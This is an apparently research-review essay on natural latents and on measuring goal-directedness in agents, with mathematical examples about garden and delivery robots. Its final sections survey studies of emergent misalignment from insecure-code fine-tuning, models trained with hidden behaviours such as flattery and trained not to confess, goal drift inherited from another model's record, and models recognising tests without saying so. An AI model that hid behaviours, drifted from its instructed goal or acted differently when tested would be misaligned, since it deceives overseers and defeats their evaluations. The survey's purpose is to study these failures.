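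Interacting agents can share information in their behavior and still have separate goals. Suppose two garden robots share one hose, and a coin toss decides which one gets it each morning. Whenever one waters, the other waits, so over ten mornings their behavior shares ten bits, and a program that clusters by shared information will tend to merge them. If the owner set their goals independently, the natural latent between the robots is just the record of who had the hose. Each robot's goal stays separate because it shows only in that robot's own behavior from month to month.

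Now suppose the owner always sets the robots to different beds. Either robot's behavior then reveals both goals, and a single variable lasts from June to July, with the value "roses for the first robot and tomatoes for the second" or the reverse. An observer can't use this natural latent to distinguish two robots with linked instructions from one system with two bodies. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the observer wants to know, but natural latents separate agents only if the agents' goals sometimes vary separately.

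### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define agents, roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slides the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time and going left 30 percent, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. The mouse also starts going left if the ice changes so that it usually slides the wrong way.

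The method distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanisms, the rules that generate those variables. The mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the probabilities for where the cheese is are all mechanisms. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds.

She then cuts connections to separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse would still respond to the odds on the cheese even if the cheese had no further effects, so the cheese is an end. The variable that adapts is a decision, the end it adapts to is a utility, and decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

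Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct picture under five assumptions. They assume, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every intervention and always breaks ties the same way, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. She must also list the variables and say which are mechanisms. If she leaves out something an agent cares about, the procedure labels its causes as the agent's goals. Kenton and colleagues call this choice of variables a frame, and Abel and colleagues cite it in support of their own argument.

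Under this definition, the boundaries of an agent are sometimes surprising. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently in that case, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a trained AI policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is.

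The agents that the procedure finds also depend on how much detail the variables capture. In a common way of training AI systems, one component, the actor, picks actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward they will bring. The procedure finds two agents in this system, an actor that pursues high predictions from the critic and a critic that pursues accurate predictions. With fewer variables, it finds one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. The procedure also merges a human and a robot that share the same utility, but they count that result as an error. A natural latent merges the two robots with matching instructions in the same way.

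A goal found in this way would satisfy mediation and redundancy if each chunk of behavior included several interventions. Suppose half of all mice seek cheese and half always go right. The two kinds act alike when the cheese is on the right, so an observer also has to see them with the cheese elsewhere, just as the neighbor had to see the robot both with and without its owner. Mediation then holds almost by assumption, because an agent that responds optimally everywhere has no mistaken beliefs, lapses or perverse planning for two chunks to share once the goal is known. The one exception is how the agent breaks ties, a lasting habit that would enter the latent like the robot's route around the pond.

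### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The adaptation test only classifies a system as an agent or not. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that comes in degrees and doesn't depend on labeling variables as mechanisms. They show that the *Discovering Agents* procedure finds an agent in one version of a mouse example but not in another, although the two versions describe the same situation and differ only in those labels.

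Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), turns Dennett's intentional stance into a number. For a given utility function, they consider a family of model agents, each of which is as random as it can be for how well it does. A parameter β sets how hard the model agent tries. At zero it acts at random, at large values it almost always takes the best action, and at negative values it tends to take the worst. In standard decision problems, the score of a policy π is

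MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(D | S) − log(1/|D|) ) ],

where D is a decision, S is the situation in which the system makes it, |D| is the number of options, π_β is the model agent's policy, and the sum runs over all the decisions. The expectation is over what the real system does. The score is the improvement in prediction over assuming that the system acts at random.

Using natural logarithms, a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 (about 0.28 bits). A mouse that always goes toward it scores 0.69 (1 bit), the highest possible for one choice between two options.

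The garden robot, which finds the right bed on 95 percent of mornings, has a MEG score of about 0.71 bits a morning. After one morning, the neighbor still had 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the robot's goal. The two figures add up to one bit because, with two equally likely goals and a robot that errs equally often under either, both measure how strongly a single choice depends on the goal. Over ten mornings, MEG rises to about 7.1 bits, but the neighbor can learn at most one bit about which goal the robot has. The rest of the MEG score is evidence that the robot isn't acting at random.

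MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them. Wind pushes it an extra square toward the cliff 30 percent of the time. The experimenters calculated the score for the true reward, then used a small neural network to search for whichever reward over squares gave the highest score. In one experiment they made the goal region larger, so that success became easier. An optimal agent scored as follows:

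| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Best score the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true reward mostly predicts less as the task gets easier, because more policies succeed at it by luck. The other column barely changes. Given a large goal region, the agent still heads for its nearest squares, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts it better than the true one does. (In the first row the search did worse than the true reward, which can happen because it isn't guaranteed to find the best reward.)

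The gap was wider in the other experiment, where policies took a random action some of the time. With 10 percent random actions, the true reward scored 2.4 and the best reward found scored 26.1. With 50 percent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The scores were probably low partly because the model agents seldom make mistakes that greatly reduce reward, whereas these policies' random actions are as likely to be a step toward the cliff as any other move. In both experiments, the goal that best predicted the behavior was often not the one that produced it.

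To calculate MEG, a researcher must choose the decisions, the variables the goal might concern, and the utility functions to consider. She must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings of behavior are not enough. The choice of variables can determine the score. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its "goal" may refer to its own actions, and a system may score low if it pursues something nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise reading a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness. The researcher also sets the agent's boundary before calculating MEG, by choosing which decisions to include.

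The pond robot shows that the goal MEG finds may fail mediation or include a habit. If the researcher considers only goals about beds, the robot scores about 0.71 bits a morning, but the goal fails mediation because the robot's route still links one chunk of mornings to the next. If she also allows goals about routes, the best score rises to about 1.4 bits, for a goal that includes both the robot's usual bed and its usual direction. MEG then treats the habit as part of the goal, as the natural latent does.

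Redundancy can also fail, as it does for the robot whose owner switched it from roses to tomatoes halfway through the summer. Each half scores 0.71 bits a morning, but a goal that mentions only beds scores zero over the whole summer because the robot visits each bed equally often. A researcher could check for this failure by fitting the goal to one half and using it to predict the other. For this robot, the prediction would score about 3.1 bits a morning worse than guessing.

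She would have to keep β fixed while doing this. MEG gives the same score to a system that minimizes something as to one that maximizes it, so with β free to turn negative, "roses" fits the late summer as well as the early summer. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign to the score of policies that do worse than chance would fix this. The minus sign would not distinguish a robot that likes roses from one that hates them and plans backward.

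If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. For example, a robot that aims for a good harvest in September, and can affect it only through the state of the soil tomorrow, will score at least as high for tomorrow's soil as for the harvest. Researchers can therefore find signs of a goal before September, but they can't tell from the score which of the two is the robot's ultimate goal.

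*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a language model's relevant abilities separately, then compares its performance on a task with what those abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of them, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may fail to build the tallest tower and still score 1. Unlike MEG, this method separates effort from ability, but it assumes that the researcher knows the goal, because she set the task.

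MacDermott and colleagues also hoped to apply MEG to the internal states of neural networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both internal representations and behavior. All of these researchers start with a system already chosen as the possible agent.

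## How well the mathematics holds under approximation

No real system satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly. A little noise rules out an exact natural latent even when most of the shared information survives. For example, *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) calculates that a bit and its copy still share 0.955 bits of information if a random bit replaces the copy one time in a hundred.

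Errors in mediation and redundancy do limited harm, because they only add up in the central theorem. The translation theorem also assumes that two observers make the same predictions, and a small error in that assumption can do a lot of damage.

### A channel that probably works

Wentworth and Lorell reported the problem in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). They imagine a channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. X₂ is a copy of X₁ if the channel works, and random and unrelated to X₁ if it is broken. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to its working.

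Alice's natural latent is the message. She can read it from X₁ with certainty, and from X₂ unless the channel is broken, so her average uncertainty about it given X₂ is about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant, which leaves about a billionth of a bit of shared information unexplained. Both latents are excellent by the usual standard, even though Alice's contains a million more bits than Bob's.

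The usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

This divergence is the extra surprise, in bits, that someone should expect if she predicts with Q when P is right. For Alice and Bob it is about 50 bits in either direction, because whichever is right, the other gave the truth a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. If the channel carries n bits and the small probability is 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k, the errors are about n·2⁻ᵏ, and the latents differ by n bits. With n = 2^(k/2), increasing k shrinks the errors in both latents, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence. A small divergence therefore can't guarantee that two observers' natural latents are similar.

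Fifty bits is small only relative to the length of the message. Alice and Bob disagree completely about whether the output will match the input, and sending one message would settle the question. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sets of predictions are intuitively very different.

### One trip in a thousand

Such a disagreement is easier to overlook in a system that nearly always behaves the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob watch a delivery robot that takes each parcel to the address on its label. On one trip in a thousand the label is unreadable, and the robot makes a detour of 100 left or right turns before it comes home. Alice is 99.9 percent sure that each robot has its own detour, which it repeats every time. Bob is 99.9 percent sure that the turns are random every time. Each gives the other's theory the remaining 0.1 percent, and neither knows in advance what the turns will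 be.

Suppose each observable is a thousand trips, one of which has an unreadable label. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about everything except the second detour. Their divergence is about 10 bits in either direction, or 0.005 bits per trip, so a researcher who compared their average forecast scores per trip could hardly tell them apart. But Alice's natural latent contains all 100 turns, while Bob's is a constant, and each is natural to within about 0.1 bits.

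A second detour would settle the argument, since two random detours would almost never match. But after a million ordinary deliveries with readable labels, Alice and Bob would still disagree exactly as much as they did at the start. People who agree about a system's usual behavior therefore can't assume that they have the same concept of what it does in rare cases. They have to compare their predictions for those cases directly.

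### Ways around the problem

One way to avoid this problem is to measure closeness differently. A reader of *Tiny Mixtures* suggested that two models should count as similar if they lead to similar ways of controlling the world. By that standard Alice and Bob are far apart, because a customer with a missing parcel would search one route on Alice's advice and the whole town on Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give up the divergence because they want to connect the theory to thermodynamics.

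Another option is to choose the latent more carefully. Resampling, which redraws each observable given the others, produces a latent for Bob that is nearly always noise but has a tiny chance of containing the message. Bob's latent still has about a million fewer bits of information about the message than Alice's, but the implications of any particular value differ by no more than about 100 bits between the two latents. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for resampled latents, but they call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

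They also suggest that both observers could look for latents that are natural under a single true distribution. This removes the disagreement by assumption, and neither observer can see the true distribution directly.

Another reader pointed out that people with two incompatible theories usually keep a separate set of concepts for each, and this suggestion fits the delivery robot best. If Alice and Bob did this, both would have the concept of a robot's own detour, and they would differ only in how likely they thought the robot was to have one.

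An observer can also check whether a latent depends on her confidence in one theory. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if a latent stays approximately natural over a weighted mixture of models as the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. In the post's example, the mixture contains several models of stock prices. If one of them draws prices at random, "market conditions" will stop being natural as that model gets more weight. Alice's detour fails in the same way. If she gave the two theories equal weight, one detour would leave her with about 51 bits of uncertainty about the other.

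### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The definition used so far is deterministic. The older, stochastic definition also allows latents that nobody can work out from the observables. Suppose you pair the temperature of a gas with a hidden coin flip. The pair is still a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because no chunk of gas reveals anything about the coin.

An early version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, used the stochastic definition and got a weaker guarantee. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that under this definition, Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's only by adding some independent noise. For example, if Alice's latent consists of a temperature and a coin flip, Bob's latent might determine the temperature but not the coin flip.

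Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, because a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. A proof that an approximate stochastic latent always comes with an approximate deterministic one would therefore be useful, and Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for one in April 2025. In August they announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a deterministic error at most nine times the stochastic error.

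In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they found a flaw in one step of the proof after about 20 hours of trying to improve the bound. With Lorell's help, they showed that this step could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof and withdrew it. The translation theorem was unaffected because it starts from a deterministic latent.

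Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In their searches over pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two. Lorell's computer-checked proof appeared seven months later, in August 2026, after about a month's work with language models. The proof also works for a formal statement of the conjecture that another researcher had written independently before Lorell's post appeared.

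That settled the conjecture, but the factor of 96 is very loose. For the bit that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the best exact stochastic mediator has a total error of about 0.34 bits, so the theorem guarantees only that the deterministic latent's error is at most 33 bits, whereas copying the first bit gives an error of 0.47 bits.

Comments on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* contain two further results. One is a computer-checked extension to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. The other is a counterexample to a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would have to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. The counterexample, which a reader posted from Claude Opus 5, uses a latent that copies the first bit of a noisy pair with some small probability and is otherwise blank. If that probability is 1 percent and the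 bits differ 10 percent of the time, the latent's redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. Lorell's theorem still holds because it limits only the total error, and a constant latent has almost the same total error as the mostly blank one.

### How small the errors can be

Even the best possible latent may leave a substantial error. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two observables. Let r₁ be what X₁ would still teach an observer about Λ after she has seen X₂, and let r₂ be the reverse. Then

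r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + ε_med,

where I is mutual information. Anything in the latent beyond what the observables share adds to the redundancy error, and so does any dependence that the latent fails to explain.

Suppose two thermometers sit side by side, and their readings follow correlated bell curves. The redundancy error of the best exact mediator grows as the readings agree more closely. It approaches half a bit for each thermometer, but falls to zero only if the readings are identical. If an observer also accepts some mediation error, the best compromise for closely matched thermometers leaves each error at about a fifth of a bit.

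The half bit also appears with Carol's coin. Once she has estimated its bias from one long batch of flips, a second batch of the same length halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the batches are. Rounding the bias coarsely reduces the redundancy error, but the longer the batches are, the more detail they share about the bias that a coarse label leaves out.

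For goals, how well the mathematics holds therefore depends largely on whether the alternatives are separate or continuous. The garden robot wants to water either the roses or the tomatoes, and the neighbor's uncertainty about which soon becomes negligible as she watches more mornings. But suppose the robot's owner can set the proportion of mornings it spends on the roses anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The proportion works just like the bias of Carol's coin, so about half a bit always remains. Observers could still agree that the robot prefers roses, but they would not share exactly the same concept of how much.

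### Program lengths instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) replaces entropy with the length of computer programs. The title refers to an ideal reasoner that looks for the shortest program that produces its data. In the paper's example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected. They must have sorted the drinks into roughly the same types after very little communication.

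Let x₁ to xₙ be strings of data, such as records of the individual drinks. Λ is now a string too, and each xᵢ has a private string for what is unique to it. Λ satisfies mediation if Λ and all the private strings together are close to the shortest description of the whole data set. It satisfies redundancy if, for each xᵢ, Λ and the private string of xᵢ are together close to the shortest description of xᵢ. Λ must include anything that several records share to satisfy mediation, and leave out anything that isn't in all of them to satisfy redundancy.

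If Λ mediates with error ε and Λ′ is redundant with error ε′, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(Λ′ | Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, K(x) is the length of the shortest program for all the data, and O(…) means "up to a constant multiple". Two natural latents can therefore each be computed from the other by a short program.

This version can apply to one particular robot. Two neighbors who have the same records of its mornings don't need to agree about how many robots prefer roses. Alice and Bob's dispute about the delivery robot also disappears once both have the records, because they can check whether the two detours match. A neighbor who has read the robot's settings can still find a latent in its behavior, as long as she doesn't give the settings to the program as background knowledge.

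The logarithm is a serious limitation. If the shortest description of the records is a million bits long, its logarithm is about 20 bits, and the theorem multiplies this by an unstated constant. A choice between two beds takes only one bit to describe, so the theorem can't establish whether two neighbors' latents agree about it. It is more useful for goals that take many bits to describe, like a plan to get someone elected mayor. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program.

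The post then sorts the drinks into types. Suppose among eight drinks, the first, second, fifth and seventh share one natural latent, the third and fourth share another, and the sixth and eighth share a third. If drinks of different types have no information in common, there is only one way to divide them, and the customer and bartender will both find it. Episodes of behavior might fall into groups in the same way, with one latent for the days Maya spends on her sister's campaign and another for the days she spends on her garden.

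The groups must share nothing, but Maya has the same accent and typing speed on all of those days. The post handles this by describing the data relative to background knowledge that both observers have. In Maya's case, the observers would already know her habits and want to find only her projects. Small differences in sorting may not matter much because, according to a footnote in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, any two members of a group are enough to establish its latent. Observers who sort a few episodes differently can therefore still agree about the rest. The post has no theorem about whether the grouping is unique when the independence is only approximate.

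One reader, apparently the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, took the result as evidence that natural latents are useful for the theory of agents and don't merely reflect a fondness for probability diagrams. The reader mainly objected that the post never proves that such latents exist in any example, and proposed a likely one, in which a fixed program processes many long random strings and is the natural latent of its outputs. The reader also objected that the theory doesn't account for how categories depend partly on what an agent cares about. For example, a bartender may sort drinks by alcohol content because the law requires it, while a customer with a nut allergy sorts them by ingredients.

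### Condensation

Both versions concern one latent shared by a whole group of observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also covers information that only some of them share. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk carries.

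Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook on each subject had its own chapter on them, the clerk would carry the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this.

In the probabilistic theory, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. The clerk fetches latents to answer a set of questions. Their total entropy counts only what each latent adds to those with broader tags, and it can never be less than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible set of questions.

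Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same observables match. For any set of tags, the latent with exactly those tags and all the latents with broader sets of tags together determine the corresponding latents in the other condensation, and vice versa. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, they match approximately, though some information may end up in latents with similar tags.

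A natural latent always gives a condensation, in which the natural latent contributes to every observable and each observable's remaining detail goes in a separate latent that contributes only to that observable. Conversely, the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observable, taken together, mediate between the observables and can be recovered from all the observables but one. This collection is a natural latent in the full sense only if almost everything the observables share is common to all of them.

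If half of the garden robots have the fault that makes them water one bed when their owner is away and the other when she is at home, then four long chunks of a robot's mornings, two of each kind, have no natural latent. Only a constant can be worked out separately from every chunk, and a constant doesn't explain why the two chunks with the owner away match each other. Condensation handles this perfectly by putting the robot's preference when its owner is away in a notebook with tags for those two chunks, and its preference when she is at home in another notebook with tags for the other two.

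If only one robot in a hundred has the fault, a different arrangement is better. One notebook, with all four tags, records the bed the robot prefers when its owner is away. A small second notebook, with tags for the chunks when she is at home, records whether the robot has the fault. The clerk then carries at most 0.08 bits more than necessary. With separate notebooks for the two preferences, the clerk would carry 0.92 bits more than necessary for a question about both kinds of morning. By this worst-case measure, the two arrangements are equally efficient when about 11 percent of robots have the fault. Describing one goal with an exception is more efficient when the fault is rarer than that, and describing two preferences is more efficient when it is more common.

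Condensation is therefore better suited than a single natural latent to goals that appear in only some contexts, because it records which contexts each goal appears in. Somebody still has to list the contexts, and the observers still have to agree about the probabilities. Alice and Bob would disagree about the delivery robot's detours as before, since Alice would need a notebook with two tags for them and Bob would not. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and that the rule for fetching notebooks is somewhat artificial.

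Some observables have no condensation that is even nearly perfect. Suppose a robot waters either the roses or the tomatoes each day, choosing at random on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Wednesday it waters the roses if the first two choices matched and the tomatoes if they didn't. The choices on any two days are independent, so no notebook can usefully have more than one tag. A visitor who asks about all three days therefore gets three bits of text for two bits of information. The robot follows a definite rule, but the rule can be detected only from all three days together.

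## What trained AI systems show about goals shared across contexts

Researchers can copy a trained AI system, retrain the copies and put them in any number of situations, which they can't do with people. Several groups have done this to study whether something behind a model's behavior carries over from one kind of context to another. None of them set out to test natural latents or reported a mediation or redundancy error, so the errors below are rough estimates from their published numbers.

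An early case was a small network that learned to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In 2023, researchers found several channels in the network that each tracked the cheese, and they could send the mouse elsewhere by editing these channels. The goal was therefore redundant over parts of the network. But the network did only one kind of task, so this result doesn't show whether a goal can be shared across unrelated tasks.

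### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this "emergent misalignment" disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the size of the effect depends on the questions. Betley's team got misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent on a set of 48.

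Suppose half of the models an observer meets have had this training and each of their answers has the same chance of being misaligned, while the other models never give a misaligned answer. If that chance is 20 percent, twenty answers from a model leave her with about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about whether it had the training. If the chance is 6 percent, twenty answers leave about 0.5 bits, and she needs a hundred to get down to 0.01. The label "misaligned" is therefore redundant over large batches of answers but not over single answers.

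The label "misaligned" meets the mediation condition less well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All the data sets produced misalignment, but of different kinds. The models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Training on blatantly bad advice also led to more absurd answers than training on subtly bad advice. So an observer who already knows that a model is misaligned can still learn from one batch of its answers what to expect in the next.

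The team also fine-tuned the code-trained model on correct health advice. This cut its misaligned answers to 0.5 percent, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. A latent that accounted for both the conversations and the code would therefore need at least two parts.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Strengthening it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, which other features controlled. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues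 (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62 percent of answers.

Nadaf presents the best case for a single common cause. He gave a model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. Repeating this in four unrelated domains gave a small subspace (a set of directions among the activations) for each. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008, the overlap between the four averaged 0.51. Blocking the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to a model that had not been fine-tuned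 this way made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. These results all come from one model, and blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the block may have prevented more than the spread of misalignment to other contexts.

These results are about causes, but a variable can cause behavior in many contexts without statistically mediating between them. For example, a building's main switch can turn off every lamp, but even when we know the switch is on, the downstairs lamps can still help predict the upstairs ones if the same family uses both. Showing mediation would require comparing models with the same value of the shared variable and finding that one batch of answers no longer helps predict another.

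An observer also cannot always infer an internal feature from behavior. When 5 percent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already much more active, but the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature fails the redundancy condition over those test answers because it cannot be inferred from them.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which makes its responses erratic whichever character it is playing. To the extent this is right, the training adds a new common cause and also weakens the link between contexts.

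### Preferences in choices and in work

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for goals that nobody had deliberately given them. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

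Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. One batch of a model's forced choices therefore predicts most of its choices in another, so a ranking of outcomes is a good candidate for a natural latent over such batches.

The two batches are the same kind of context, though. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60 percent of the time. In a harder test, Zhou and Ackerman had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who couldn't see the offer then compared the model's work for an outcome it ranked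 high with its work for one it ranked low.

The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. If that rate held throughout, the judges' verdict on a pair of entries would give about 0.0004 bits of information about which outcome the model preferred. When the researchers instead urged the model to do its best, the entry written with that encouragement won 77 percent of the time, which gives about 0.22 bits, so the models could have written better. Their work also depended somewhat on what the sponsor offered to fund, and was worse when that was something harmful. The ranking that explains the models' choices between outcomes doesn't show in the quality of their writing, so it fails redundancy almost completely over those two kinds of behavior.

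Other work finds a partial connection between preferences and actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) has models choose between actions with uncertain results and reports that preferences inferred from these choices describe later actions much better than the models' own statements do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers and uses the estimates to predict how they play the last round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions are most consistently wrong about how much the model tries to earn for itself.

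In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), models had to carry out the task they chose. Nearly all 20 preferred questions that called for the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything. The same preference appears in two quite different contexts, but almost every model has it, so someone who already knows about it learns little about a particular model from either context. The models differed more when they had tools and free time. Two drew fractals and other mathematical pictures, while another read astronomy news. These differences would have been hard to predict from their free essays, 84 percent of which had the same contemplative tone.

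A model can also play characters with different preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* to predict how much a model liked each task from its activations while the model acted as an ordinary assistant. When the model was told to play an evil character, its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the same program's predictions still had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences. When a character chose between two tasks, adding the direction the program had learned to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other could raise the chance of choosing the first from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over six characters.

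The characters therefore share part of a mechanism for preferring things, but not the preferences themselves, much as a thermometer works the same way in a freezer and an oven but gives different readings. The team looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same under every character and found no clear sign of one.

### Goals that come from instructions

A language model can also get its goal from its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit for an imaginary investment fund, then sent messages urging them to care about emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions almost perfectly for 30 rounds. An observer could have worked out the instructed goal from any stretch of their trading, so redundancy held.

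Models often stopped following their instructed goal when they took over a portfolio, and the record of past decisions, from a copy of GPT-4o-mini that had drifted toward low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and an observer who saw only their trades would have inferred the wrong instructions. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to its instructed goal in every version of the experiment.

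In another version, the researchers replaced the profit goal with an emissions goal halfway through. In almost every run, the model then pursued one goal or the other completely. Its goal was steady and easy to identify, but it was sometimes the old one. A natural latent over those later rounds would be the goal the model was pursuing, which an observer can't determine from the instructions alone.

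Steadiness in one setting also didn't guarantee it in another. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to treat the sickest first, most of them recovered well from another model's bad record. But the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted ordinary pressure in the trading simulation, were less steady under it here. (There were only five runs of each emergency-room experiment.)

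### Finding a planted behavior

Audits test redundancy more directly, because the researchers know the answer and the auditor has to infer it from behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. The guesses included the right behavior in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it also had the best additional tool, which had the model complete many varied pieces of text.

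The best context for identifying a behavior depended on the behavior. From ordinary chats, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from a fixed set of scenarios, mostly about sabotage, it identified the concern for animals in only 37 runs and the deference in 41.

These rates overstate the redundancy error, which depends on what an ideal observer could infer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. They also found that models trained on documents describing the planted behavior were easier to audit than models trained on sample conversations. If the training method leaves traces in several contexts, the behavior alone won't satisfy mediation.

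### When a model recognizes a test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and models often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document published with the model, describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and adds that the model doesn't always mention this awareness.

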